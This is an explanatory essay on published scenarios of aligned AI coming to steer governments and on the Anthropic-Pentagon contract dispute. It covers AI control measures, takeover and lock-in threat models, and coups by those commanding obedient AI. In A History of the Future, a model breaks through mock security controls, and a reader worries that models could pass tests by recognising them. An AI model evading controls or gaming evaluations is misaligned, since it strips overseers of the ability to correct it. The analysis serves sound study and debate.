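# Scenarios from 2023 to 2025 in which aligned AI comes to govern

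## What these scenarios are and how to read them

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers, laboratory staff and novelists published detailed accounts of how very capable artificial intelligence (AI) might come to steer or run a government. In these accounts, power changes hands even though the AI mostly does what the people in control of it want, or those people believe that it does. Stories about AI and power are more usually about a machine that rebels.

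A president with an AI adviser that knows more than her whole staff might consult it on a trade dispute, then a border war, then the budget. If the advice works out, she might follow it more often, and by her third year sign nearly everything it drafts. She would still have all her powers and could refuse at any time. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to this in one of its two endings. The AI still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities "almost always accept its recommendations".

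The president governs such a country if governing means holding the office and being able to say no. But the AI, or perhaps whoever trained it and can retrain it, is better described as governing if the word means deciding what the state does in practice. The president's habit is called deference, in which people keep the formal right to decide but almost always do what the AI recommends.

### The basic terms

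An AI is aligned when it reliably pursues the goals its makers meant it to have. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, counts alignment as solved once a known method makes AI systems "share their developer's goals". The developer may be a company, a ministry or a dictator's relative, so an aligned AI can serve a tyrant.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including politics and persuasion, which matter more here than mathematics. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their first aligned superintelligence as much better than Einstein at physics and much better than Bismarck at politics. A minister who disagreed with such an adviser would presumably lose the argument, even if she was right.

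Compute is the computing hardware and running time that AI systems need. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Kokotajlo and colleagues use a figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for training OpenAI's GPT-4. Compute matters politically because it limits how many copies of an AI can run at once, so when AIs do most of the work, whoever owns the data centres controls most of the workforce.

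Hard power is the ability to compel by force. In these scenarios it passes to whoever commands the AIs that run armies and industry, who may not be the person the constitution names. Lock-in means that those in power can keep their position indefinitely. Regimes have so far ended because rulers died, soldiers mutinied, money ran out or rivals grew stronger, and an obedient AI army could remove several of those causes at once.

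The job that people give an AI also matters. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) distinguished an oracle, which only answers questions, from a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign, which has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world". *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, suggests sorting such systems partly by how much say humans continue to have, and repeats Bostrom's caution that there is only a fine line between genie and sovereign. The president's adviser is designed as an oracle, but by her third year the president governs much as a sovereign AI would have governed without her, except that she could still stop taking its advice.

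### Acceptance and the right to rule

Even if her voters are delighted with all this, whether the arrangement is legitimate depends on what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses. The sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate when the people under it believe in it, out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. Other theorists mean that the regime has a right to rule, and they call the authority of a regime that rules without that right merely effective, or de facto.

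In AI scenarios, legitimacy should mean a right to rule. Weber's sense of the term, which rests on people's belief in a regime, is useful to sociologists because that belief helps explain why the regime lasts. But a ruler's superintelligence might be persuasive enough to produce the belief on demand, which makes belief a poor test of legitimacy in these scenarios.

Some theories base a ruler's right to rule on fair procedure. For John Locke, it depended on whether people had consented to hand over their authority, while modern democrats look to elections and to laws that citizens can contest. Other theories base the right on good results. Joseph Raz held that an authority is justified when people who follow its directives act better on the reasons they already have than they would by relying on their own judgment, as when a patient follows a doctor's orders. A ruler can meet one of these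 standards without meeting the other, and many theorists want some of each.

The president's case shows how far procedure and results can diverge. She won an election, but nobody voted for the adviser whose drafts she signs, however excellent its results may be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Pettit holds that a state may impose a just social order and still be illegitimate if it imposes that order in the wrong way. On this view, an AI could bring fair courts and an end to poverty and still have no right to rule. Philosophers dispute whether good results alone could ever be enough, and several of the scenarios depend on an answer they don't give.

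### Forecasts, recommendations and fiction

An account of AI rule may be a forecast, a recommendation or fiction, and readers who mistake one for another will misunderstand it.

A forecaster tries to say what will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, write that their "goal is predictive accuracy". They insist that they are not proposing even their more hopeful ending as a plan. The merit of a forecast is that it can be checked against events. Writing one out in full can also expose a step that makes no sense, or a question nobody had thought to ask. But a forecast cannot show that its outcome is good. A single storyline also hides some of the forecasters' uncertainty. When they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median, the year by which they thought the chances were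 even, was somewhat later.

In July 2026, the same group, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing laboratories to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A proposal like that should be judged by whether it would work and whether its aim justifies the drawbacks. It can be sound even if no government is likely to adopt it, so it is not evidence about what governments will do.

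Novelists can show better than most forecasters what it would be like to live under an AI administration, or why a decent official might hand over one more decision. But Kokotajlo (2021) complained in *What 2026 Looks Like* that most storytellers start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas reality "proceeds from past to future". A plausible novel is therefore weak evidence that anything in it will happen.

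These categories overlap. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, and Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, told its lead author that parts of it had felt to her like science fiction. A forecast can also influence policy. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios.

Some policy planners avoid all three genres. For *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations started from nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold and whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding safety agreement. Of the 512 possible combinations, it discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into five futures. These are meant for officials to test policies against, not as predictions. Using several futures guards against becoming too attached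 to one story, but none of the nine conditions concerns who inside the leading project gives the AI its orders.

### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

Good detail makes a story easier to picture, and people tend to mistake that for a reason to believe it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A story is true only if all of its parts are true, so each added part can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged.

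Consider a story in five steps. Superintelligence arrives within ten years; it is aligned; one country's project is well ahead of the rest; a committee of officials and executives takes charge of that project; and the committee stays in charge. Give each step a generous 70% chance, assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the first two together is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. With the third it falls to 34%, with the fourth to 24%, and for the whole story it is

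0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17,

about one in six. Steps at 90% each would give 59%. Ten steps at 70% would give less than 3%, and a scenario of any length has many more than ten. The steps need not be independent of each other for this to hold, since each figure already takes the earlier steps as given.

Kokotajlo accepts the point, and told Collier that a fully fleshed-out story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims. He recommends scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting. He argues that writing the steps down shows whether they fit together, and that two people who argue about "fast" or "slow" progress may discover from each other's stories that they meant different things.

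Critics of scenarios sometimes miss that this calculation gives the chance of only one path, and other paths may lead to the same outcome. If four scenarios exclude one another, have a 10% chance each, and all end with a small group in command of the most capable AI, then the chance of that outcome is at least 40%. The main claim to take from a scenario is therefore usually shorter than the scenario itself, for instance that control of the leading AI tends to end up in few hands. The names, dates and committee votes are a way to test whether that claim is still plausible when the events are worked out in detail.

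### Two forerunners

*What 2026 Looks Like* is the direct predecessor of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo posted it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, for a workshop on such stories. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 as if the previous years had gone as he described. He said at the time that he fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story.

Kokotajlo's essay diverged from events less than he had feared. "He got it all right", Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, before listing exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in 2024 as the essay had predicted. AI learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, about three years earlier than Kokotajlo expected. The flood of AI propaganda he predicted did not come. In his interview with Collier, Kokotajlo took credit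 for predicting useful AI assistants and systems in which several AI agents check one another's work. He conceded that he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. Alexander and Kokotajlo both helped write *AI 2027* and have an interest in the earlier essay's reputation, but Collier, who calls herself a sensible moderate by instinct, also found it "frighteningly accurate".

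However, Kokotajlo's correct predictions are mostly about technology, and his largest miss is about politics. By 2026 in his story, censorship and propaganda have divided the internet into territories belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. He now thinks he was probably wrong about this, but he is very uncertain because people who run influence campaigns do not publish their results. He also drafted part of a chapter on 2027 in which AI takes over, but he found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about and posted the essay without that chapter. His good record therefore includes no prediction about an AI, or the people behind one, taking power.

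The first well-known sketch of benevolent machine rule from the period itself gives even less detail on that point. In April 2023 Aaronson and Barak, both theoretical computer scientists, set out five extreme outcomes in *Five Worlds of AI*, without assigning them probabilities. They borrowed the format from a famous 1995 paper on the possible worlds of computational complexity. In AI-Fizzle progress stalls, and in Paperclipalypse the AIs wipe out humanity. Futurama and AI-Dystopia have the same technology, with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, but differ in who gains from it.

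Singularia is the world in which AI rules and the result is good. It differs from Futurama less in how much good AI does than in who acts. In Futurama, people use even clever AIs as tools, and feel no more inferior to them than to a car that outruns them. In Singularia, the AIs improve themselves without human data or hardware, pursue their own goals in the physical world, and treat humans "like benevolent gods". In Bostrom's terms, the AIs in Futurama are oracles and genies, while those in Singularia are sovereigns.

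Aaronson and Barak explain how the reign of the gods begins in Singularia in half a sentence, saying that the AIs turn out kind either through careful design or as a by-product of their human origins. They don't say who designed the AIs, on whose authority, or whether anyone had the chance to object. For Futurama, they want antitrust and open-science rules to keep power from collecting in a few companies or governments, and they count people's loss of the ability to refuse or subvert orders among the evils of AI-Dystopia. For Singularia, they call regulation presumably superfluous, except perhaps to speed things up. They thus drop the concern about concentrated power in the one world where the concentration is total. This is reasonable in a short essay that promises only a sketch, but it leaves the political part of the story to later writers.

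### Four questions for every scenario

A reader can get at that missing part by putting the same four questions to each scenario.

1. **By what route does the AI come to govern?** The president slid into deference one good decision at a time. Singularia has no route at all, only a destination.
2. **Who ends up holding power?** It may be the AI, the official who nominally commands it, the company that trained it, or a committee that the public has barely heard of.
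3. **What gives that holder a right to rule?** An election or a treaty would be an answer from procedure, and peace and plenty would be an answer from results. Popularity is neither.
4. **What could check or undo the arrangement?** The president can still overrule her adviser, for as long as she can tell when she ought to. In Singularia nobody can overrule anyone, and the humans there depend on the gods staying kind.

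## Two essays of 2024: a state-run project and a coalition of democracies

Singularia doesn't explain how its rulers gain power. Two essays from 2024 do, though in both the ruler is a government that commands AI rather than the AI itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superintelligence, published *Situational Awareness* in June. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October. Both men had a financial stake in AI, Amodei through Anthropic and Aschenbrenner through an investment firm he had just founded, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

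### The Project

Most of Aschenbrenner's 165 pages concern how fast AI will improve and what could go wrong. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he turns to who will be in charge. He presents his main claim there as a forecast that the US government will not let a San Francisco start-up build superintelligence by itself, whether or not anyone likes it. But he also spends much of the chapter recommending a government project, which he argues is the only sane option.

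His model for the forecast is the spring of 2020. In late February of that year, as he recalls, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects Washington to be just as late with AI, and then just as drastic:

1. During 2025 and 2026, AI overtakes people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and earns the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year.
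2. Something frightens officials. A model might help a novice make a bioweapon or hack a critical system on its own, or the public might learn that Chinese spies have penetrated the American laboratories.
3. Around 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress start to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.
4. The leading laboratories agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power.
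5. By 2027 or 2028 a few hundred researchers have moved to a secure site. AIs speed up AI research enormously in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030.

The blogger Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls this the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. That is a little unfair, since Aschenbrenner expects the companies to stay private, in an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the government forces a merger. Aschenbrenner's idea spread quickly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits his essay with helping to bring it into the mainstream, and notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

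Aschenbrenner wants the state in charge for three reasons. He doubts that any private company could protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and a stolen copy of a superintelligence would work as well as the original. He also expects competing companies to find it hard to slow down for safety, because a pause helps any rival that keeps going, whereas a merged project could use some of its lead to be more cautious. Finally, he thinks only a government could make other countries accept limits on their own projects.

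Aschenbrenner thinks that the head of a company with superintelligence could plausibly carry out a coup against the US government. He adds in a note that this person wouldn't need employees to cooperate, since AI would have replaced most of them. Democracies put elected governments in control of the military, and he expects superintelligence to be, at first, the most powerful military weapon, so he wants it under the same chain of command.

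Aschenbrenner says little about who would be in that chain of command. The president would presumably be at the top, as with nuclear weapons, followed by whoever runs the project. Congress would provide the money and some oversight. Congress and the vice president knew nothing of the original Manhattan Project, and to avoid a repeat he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO allies might join through a pact like the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear research and promised not to use the weapon on others without each other's consent. He thinks such allies would be a further check. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out what a sane chain of command would look like.

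He trusts the government more than a company for a reason he calls Burkean, after Edmund Burke, who preferred institutions that had survived to newly designed ones. Courts, elections, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries. He writes that the special governance arrangements of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, who returned within days.

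The problem with this argument is that the old checks depend on people. A general can refuse an illegal order only if the order has to go through a general. Aschenbrenner comes closest to answering this when he says that the US military could already seize power, or kill almost every civilian, if it wanted to. But the military has more than a million people, and a would-be dictator would need a great many of them to cooperate. The remark about a chief executive who no longer needs employees also applies to a president who no longer needs soldiers. Aschenbrenner could reply that a private ruler would have the same advantage without facing elections. That is a good reason to prefer a government project to a company's, but it doesn't make the government's safe.

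Once the world is stable, he expects private firms to develop civilian uses of superintelligence, much as Boeing went from building bombers to building the 707. The government would keep the military uses permanently. He doesn't say who would decide that the world was stable and the emergency over, and the officials in charge would have an obvious motive to decide that it wasn't.

### Muddling through alignment

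It might help to train the AI itself to refuse illegal orders, as a good general would. Aschenbrenner lists following the law among the basic constraints he would want on a superintelligence, but he says nobody yet knows how to guarantee any such constraint. In *IIIc. Superalignment* he describes a "default plan" for finding out.

The main method when he wrote was reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model tries things, people rate the results, and training strengthens whatever they rated well. This fails once the raters can't judge the work. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, a human rater can't tell whether the code contains a back door.

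The default plan has two stages. In the first, researchers combine several imperfect methods to align models that are only somewhat better than people. AI assistants can point human reviewers to suspicious lines of code. Researchers can train a model to be honest on questions they can check, then study whether the honesty carries over to questions they can't. Aschenbrenner and colleagues at OpenAI had tried something similar, with a small model supervising a larger one, and it closed only part of the gap between them. Researchers can also look for signs of lying inside the network, read the model's written reasoning, or plant faults to see whether safety training removes them.

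In the second stage, millions of copies of these models do the research needed to align their more capable successors. Meanwhile, the developers keep the systems on isolated computers, use other AIs to monitor them, and leave dangerous subjects such as biology out of their training, so that an alignment failure is not necessarily a catastrophe.

Aschenbrenner is optimistic about the first stage and frightened of the second. He concedes in a note that muddling through is "in some sense a terrible plan", though it may be the only one available. By the end, people would be unable to check what the AIs told them. He wants officials to take the approval of each new generation as seriously as the launch of a military operation, but the approving official would be relying on safety research that AIs had done on AIs. Officials would therefore be deferring to AI before it had any formal role in government.

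*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that a plan to automate alignment research could fail even if none of the AIs tried to sabotage it. Alignment research involves many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. Errors would therefore pass unnoticed, and people could combine even correct results into an overconfident judgement that a model was safe. Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this problem. He worried that alignment would be harder to automate than other AI research because it has fewer trustworthy measures, and he proposed developing better ones in advance and demanding very high confidence before each step.

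Some later evidence is encouraging. In 2026, researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog set AI agents to work on ten kinds of alignment failure. For deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced human researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But the agents had benchmark scores to aim at, so their success is weak evidence about research where nobody knows how to measure success, which is the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

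### The entente

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei mostly sets this problem aside to describe how good things could be if everything goes right. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each running perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He is confident that such AI would improve health, but he sees no strong reason to think it would favour democracy, since better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats.

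He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", a name he takes from a then forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, a think tank. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use this lead to gain clear military superiority (the stick), and offer a share in the benefits of AI (the carrot) to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain and giving up the contest.

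Amodei then turns to politics inside each country. Once democracies have the upper hand abroad, they could supply people in autocracies with information and AI services that the regimes cannot block. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI more skilled than Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. If it all works, the result might be an "eternal 1991", with democracy permanently ahead, as it seemed to be when the Soviet Union fell.

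The physicist Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests. A race is certainly a poor idea if the winner can't control its AI, and Amodei's essay avoids this problem by assuming the AI is aligned. Even on that assumption, the strategy has a political weakness, because a coalition strong enough to offer every other country this bargain is also strong enough to impose a much worse one. Amodei asked for "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the carrot and the stick, but he proposed nothing to restrain a coalition that chose badly.

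### What AI would do in government

Amodei also hopes AI could make court decisions in democratic states more impartial. Law relies on vague standards such as "cruel and unusual punishment", which judges apply with their own biases, and he considers AI the first technology able to make such judgements in a repeatable way. Researchers could also examine an AI for hidden bias more closely than anyone can examine a judge. He suggests that AI might monitor courts and police for violations of basic rights.

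For public services, he wants an AI that helps each person get everything the law entitles them to, such as health benefits and social security, and comply with confusing rules. AI could also gather citizens' opinions and look for common ground among them.

People keep the final decisions in most of Amodei's scenario. He says he is not proposing to replace judges, and sees AI as at least an aid to them. AI would also help people claim benefits that legislatures have already granted. He does not think it right to force AI's advantages on people who refuse them, even though he fears some will fall far behind as a result.

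He is less clear about the economy. He doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy, and thinks governments should not hand over their economic policy even if it could. He then suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match or exceed the 10% annual growth that several East Asian countries once sustained, and wonders how to get developing countries to adopt them while respecting their right to self-determination. He seems to distinguish between running the whole economy and controlling a few important policies, but an AI finance minister that did only the latter would still be governing.

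His boldest suggestion, made in one sentence near the end, is that AI systems might run the economy if human labour loses its value. They would distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, by a standard that derives ultimately from human values. He offers this as one of several possibilities, all of which he says have serious problems. It would give AI a larger role in government than anything he proposes for the courts, because deciding who gets what is a large part of politics.

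### The 2026 revision

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which, unlike the earlier essay, discusses how democracies might misuse their lead. He ranks the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power: the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, undemocratic countries that only host large data centres third, and AI companies fourth.

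Amodei's reason for worrying about democracies is also an objection to Aschenbrenner's state-run project. Repression has always needed many people, and there are limits to what most of them will do. AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that keep its army and intelligence services from turning on its own citizens. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there could be too few "fingers on the button", allowing a handful of people to operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

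He still wants to arm democracies with AI, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so an autocracy that took the lead might be impossible to catch. But he now wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely. He thinks autonomous weapons and AI strategists have legitimate uses but need close oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. He doubts that existing law is enough. The US government could probably record every public conversation without breaching the Constitution, and AI could now infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He would support new legislation against this, or even a constitutional amendment.

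Amodei finds it "somewhat awkward" to include companies like his own. They control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could in principle brainwash. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so he ranks them last. He argues that ordinary corporate governance, designed to protect shareholders, is probably inadequate for AI companies. He suggests that they publicly promise not to privately build or stockpile military hardware, and not to let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability. Such promises would be worth more if an outsider could enforce them. He says that companies need careful watching and that their ties to government must have limits, but he doesn't say who would set those limits.

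### Who commands, and who could stop them

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want an AI that obeys and an elected government that gives the orders. Aschenbrenner describes one dominant government and one merged project, with allies as junior partners. Amodei describes a coalition of several governments and expects companies to cooperate closely with them. In both essays, the right to rule comes from elections and constitutional procedure for Americans or for citizens of the coalition. Everyone else would live under an order they had no vote in and would have to be content with its benefits. Other writers would rather spread control among many countries from the start.

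Aschenbrenner and Amodei differ more on what would stop whoever holds power from keeping it. Aschenbrenner relies on American institutions largely as they are, with Senate confirmation and allied partners added. By 2026 Amodei thinks some of those institutions are already eroding and AI could bypass the rest, so he wants new laws and more people whose cooperation is necessary. Amodei's position is stronger because it addresses the loss of soldiers who can disobey orders. But neither describes when the leading power would give up its lead. Amodei hopes the democracies can make their lead durable, so his "eternal 1991" would be a deliberate lock-in, though of a system whose rulers can still lose elections.

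### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Both plans need companies and the state to work together, and the best test so far of whether they will is the dispute between Amodei's company, Anthropic, and the Pentagon. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept on 24 February, Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant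 supply-chain risk.

That label is for suppliers who might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company, and began removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic pointed out that the department also wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

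The Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. A federal court in San Francisco granted the company a preliminary injunction in March, according to the legal publication Lawfare, and in August the court found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk covered by the law, Bot Mutiny reports.

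At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said it was untrue that the company could reach into a military operation and switch Claude off. In remarks that Courthouse News reported, he said the remaining fear was that a future version might contain limits the Pentagon couldn't detect, and he argued that the Pentagon could deal with that less intrusively than with a blacklist. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, was unconvinced. He said that AI would be "totally different" in three months and that everyone knew the department would need the newer model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He and Judge Neomi Rao also suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason enough to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic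 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in late November.

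Aschenbrenner was right that the state would insist on commanding the AI its military uses, but so far he has been wrong about how smoothly that would go. His comparison with Boeing doesn't fit well, because an air force can inspect a bomber and then keep it unchanged, while an AI developer releases a new model every few months and can't fully explain how it works. If the danger is the developer's influence, changing suppliers won't remove it, since every developer trains its own models. The government might conclude that it has to control the training. That would create something like the Project, but through conflict rather than a "voluntary" merger.

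Aschenbrenner's constitutional checks did operate, in that Anthropic took the Pentagon to court and won one of its two cases. The San Francisco court stepped in within weeks, but the appeals court ruled more than six months after Anthropic sued. In April, it had declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing an active military conflict. Aschenbrenner expects the situation to change every week during the intelligence explosion.

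The dispute also leaves open who should set the limits. The government complained that Anthropic might build its "private view of morality" into Claude, as a Lawfare summary put it. The complaint is reasonable, since nobody elected Anthropic. But the company's two restrictions closely match dangers that Amodei wants the law to guard against when democracies use AI. Without such laws, the restrictions depend on a supplier's contract, and the Pentagon can look for another supplier. Training the AI to refuse illegal orders wouldn't settle who sets the limits either. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses and might accept such a model in principle, but it would have to trust the developer about which orders the model would refuse.

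## "A History of the Future": obedient AI without a single ruler

In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), by L Rudolf L, nobody commands the most capable AI. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both assume that somebody will, though they disagree about who should. In L Rudolf L's scenario, huge numbers of people and organisations give orders to huge numbers of AIs. The AIs obey, but by 2040 humans "make almost no meaningful decisions about the trajectory of the world".

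Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, published "A History of the Future" in three parts on his blog and posted the combined version on the forum LessWrong in February 2025. The story is a forecast of how things might go if current trends in AI continue. Laine made it "deliberately extremely specific", including real companies and politicians, because he preferred concrete guesses to safe generalities.

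### 2025 to 2027: AI learns to code

In the first part, AI becomes excellent at work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematical proofs. By 2027 a simple app costs a few dollars to make. But AI is unreliable on long projects with vague goals, so people still run companies and ministries.

In "A History of the Future", whoever trains a model decides its goals. By 2027 researchers can make a model that accepts having its goals changed, a property called corrigibility, or one that resists. Anthropic also seems to have found a way to change the goal of a model it has already trained. In one experiment, a model pursues the goal of writing a sad novel so strongly that it breaks through mock security controls to undo cheerful edits. The researchers change its goal to writing a happy novel, which it then pursues just as strongly.

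Laine says little about how anyone made the AI obedient. One reader on LessWrong complained that he was "just handwavily saying" that corrigibility had been solved, and another worried that a model might pass the tests because it recognised that it was being tested. Laine has to assume that alignment works to ask what would happen next, but he gives little reason to expect that it will.

China makes the most use of AI in government. AI censors messages instantly, and most Communist Party members must attend weekly sessions with an AI tutor in Xi Jinping Thought. The Party also heavily subsidises the AI industry. The American government tightens its limits on chip exports, makes it easier to build power plants and data centres, and starts secret research on AI for cyberwarfare. Britain and the European Union follow the technology more closely than other governments do, through public bodies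 that study AI safety. Britain also loosens its planning rules for data centres.

### 2027 to 2030: officials miss the warning

In late 2027 Anthropic's leaders meet President Trump and other senior officials to tell them that the company's new model, Claude Epic, is AGI. The officials can't see what is special about it. Since 2025, most people have been unable to tell which model is smarter, and many officials think the sudden collapse in software prices was the great event everyone kept predicting. OpenAI and Google have also told them to expect a gradual boost to the economy.

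Aschenbrenner thought a frightening event would push the US government to take over the laboratories. In Laine's scenario, officials get used to each advance before the next one arrives, so nothing frightens them into starting the Project.

Claude Epic can do almost everything an AI researcher does, and by 2028 Anthropic has AIs that are far better than people at coding and mathematics, but not obviously better at judging which research is worth doing. Google DeepMind's AI helps physicists unify general relativity and quantum mechanics. One reader called this unrealistic, and Laine conceded that he was no expert. After failing to dominate the world by building AGI, OpenAI turns to household robots.

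In "A History of the Future", simple filters check nearly every digital message in China, and an AI with a graduate's understanding of politics reviews the suspicious ones. Beijing sells this system abroad. Russia soon replaces it with a worse one of its own, because a foreign supplier could threaten the regime by withdrawing the censorship or changing what the system promotes. North Korea and Equatorial Guinea buy it anyway, which brings them closer to being Chinese client states. The Pentagon's later worry about Anthropic was much like Russia's.

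Democracies argue about whether to keep a "human in the loop", a person who has to approve what the AI does. In 2028 the EU passes a law requiring one. American critics of a similar bill say people would just rubber-stamp the AI's work and collect a salary. The bill's cleverer supporters agree, but think such jobs are a good way to support people who would otherwise be out of work. The Republicans oppose the idea and win the presidency that year. Britain's "geopolitical weight rounds to zero", but it becomes a centre for AI research and a place where Americans can see policies tried out.

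### 2030 to 2040: the robots

Around 2030, people still set the strategy of companies and governments, though they delegate more of it as the AIs improve. Many office workers spend a few hours a day approving decisions that a law or contract requires a human to approve. Governments often use other AIs to check that companies obey these laws.

Then robots begin to build robots. Factories ship 40 million humanoid robots in 2033. By 2035 the world's robots can do the work of about a billion people, and by 2040 the work of 4.5 trillion, or more than 500 for each person alive today.

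The Republicans narrowly keep the White House in 2032 after promising to spread robot ownership. Their PROSPER Act divides the country into small territories and requires a local licence to sell robot services to consumers in each one. Laine imagines a Joe Smith in Prescott, Arizona, who buys ten plumbing robots with a government loan and lets AI run the business. On paper he owns a small firm rather than receiving welfare. But the licences often go to whoever started with the most money and connections, and in many places a few families end up with most of the income-earning property.

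The Chinese Communist Party automates most of its military so that unrest among human soldiers can't threaten it. In 2034 it tells citizens to accept stagnant living standards while the state builds robots. North Korea, which no longer needs its people, lets many of them starve and sterilises nearly all the rest. The Chinese leadership then argues over what it owes its population, and commits to keeping at least a billion Han Chinese alive, free to have children and living on the equivalent of about $40,000 a year, under the Party's permanent control.

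AI also takes over some diplomacy. In 2037 America and China launch high-speed weapons at each other's uninhabited factories on Mars. While the weapons are still accelerating, AI diplomats agree to split the solar system between the two countries, so the weapons cut their engines early and miss.

### Why nobody takes over

In this story, a lead in AI is hard to turn into control of everything else. AIs speed up AI research, but they have to wait for experiments that use a lot of compute, so no laboratory suddenly gets far ahead of the others. Until 2027, open-source models stay within a year of the best ones. A rogue AI would face many capable AIs working for other people, and by the 2030s AIs have proved the most important software secure or tested it very thoroughly. Robots take years to build in large numbers, and by then two superpowers are building them, each afraid to let the other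 win.

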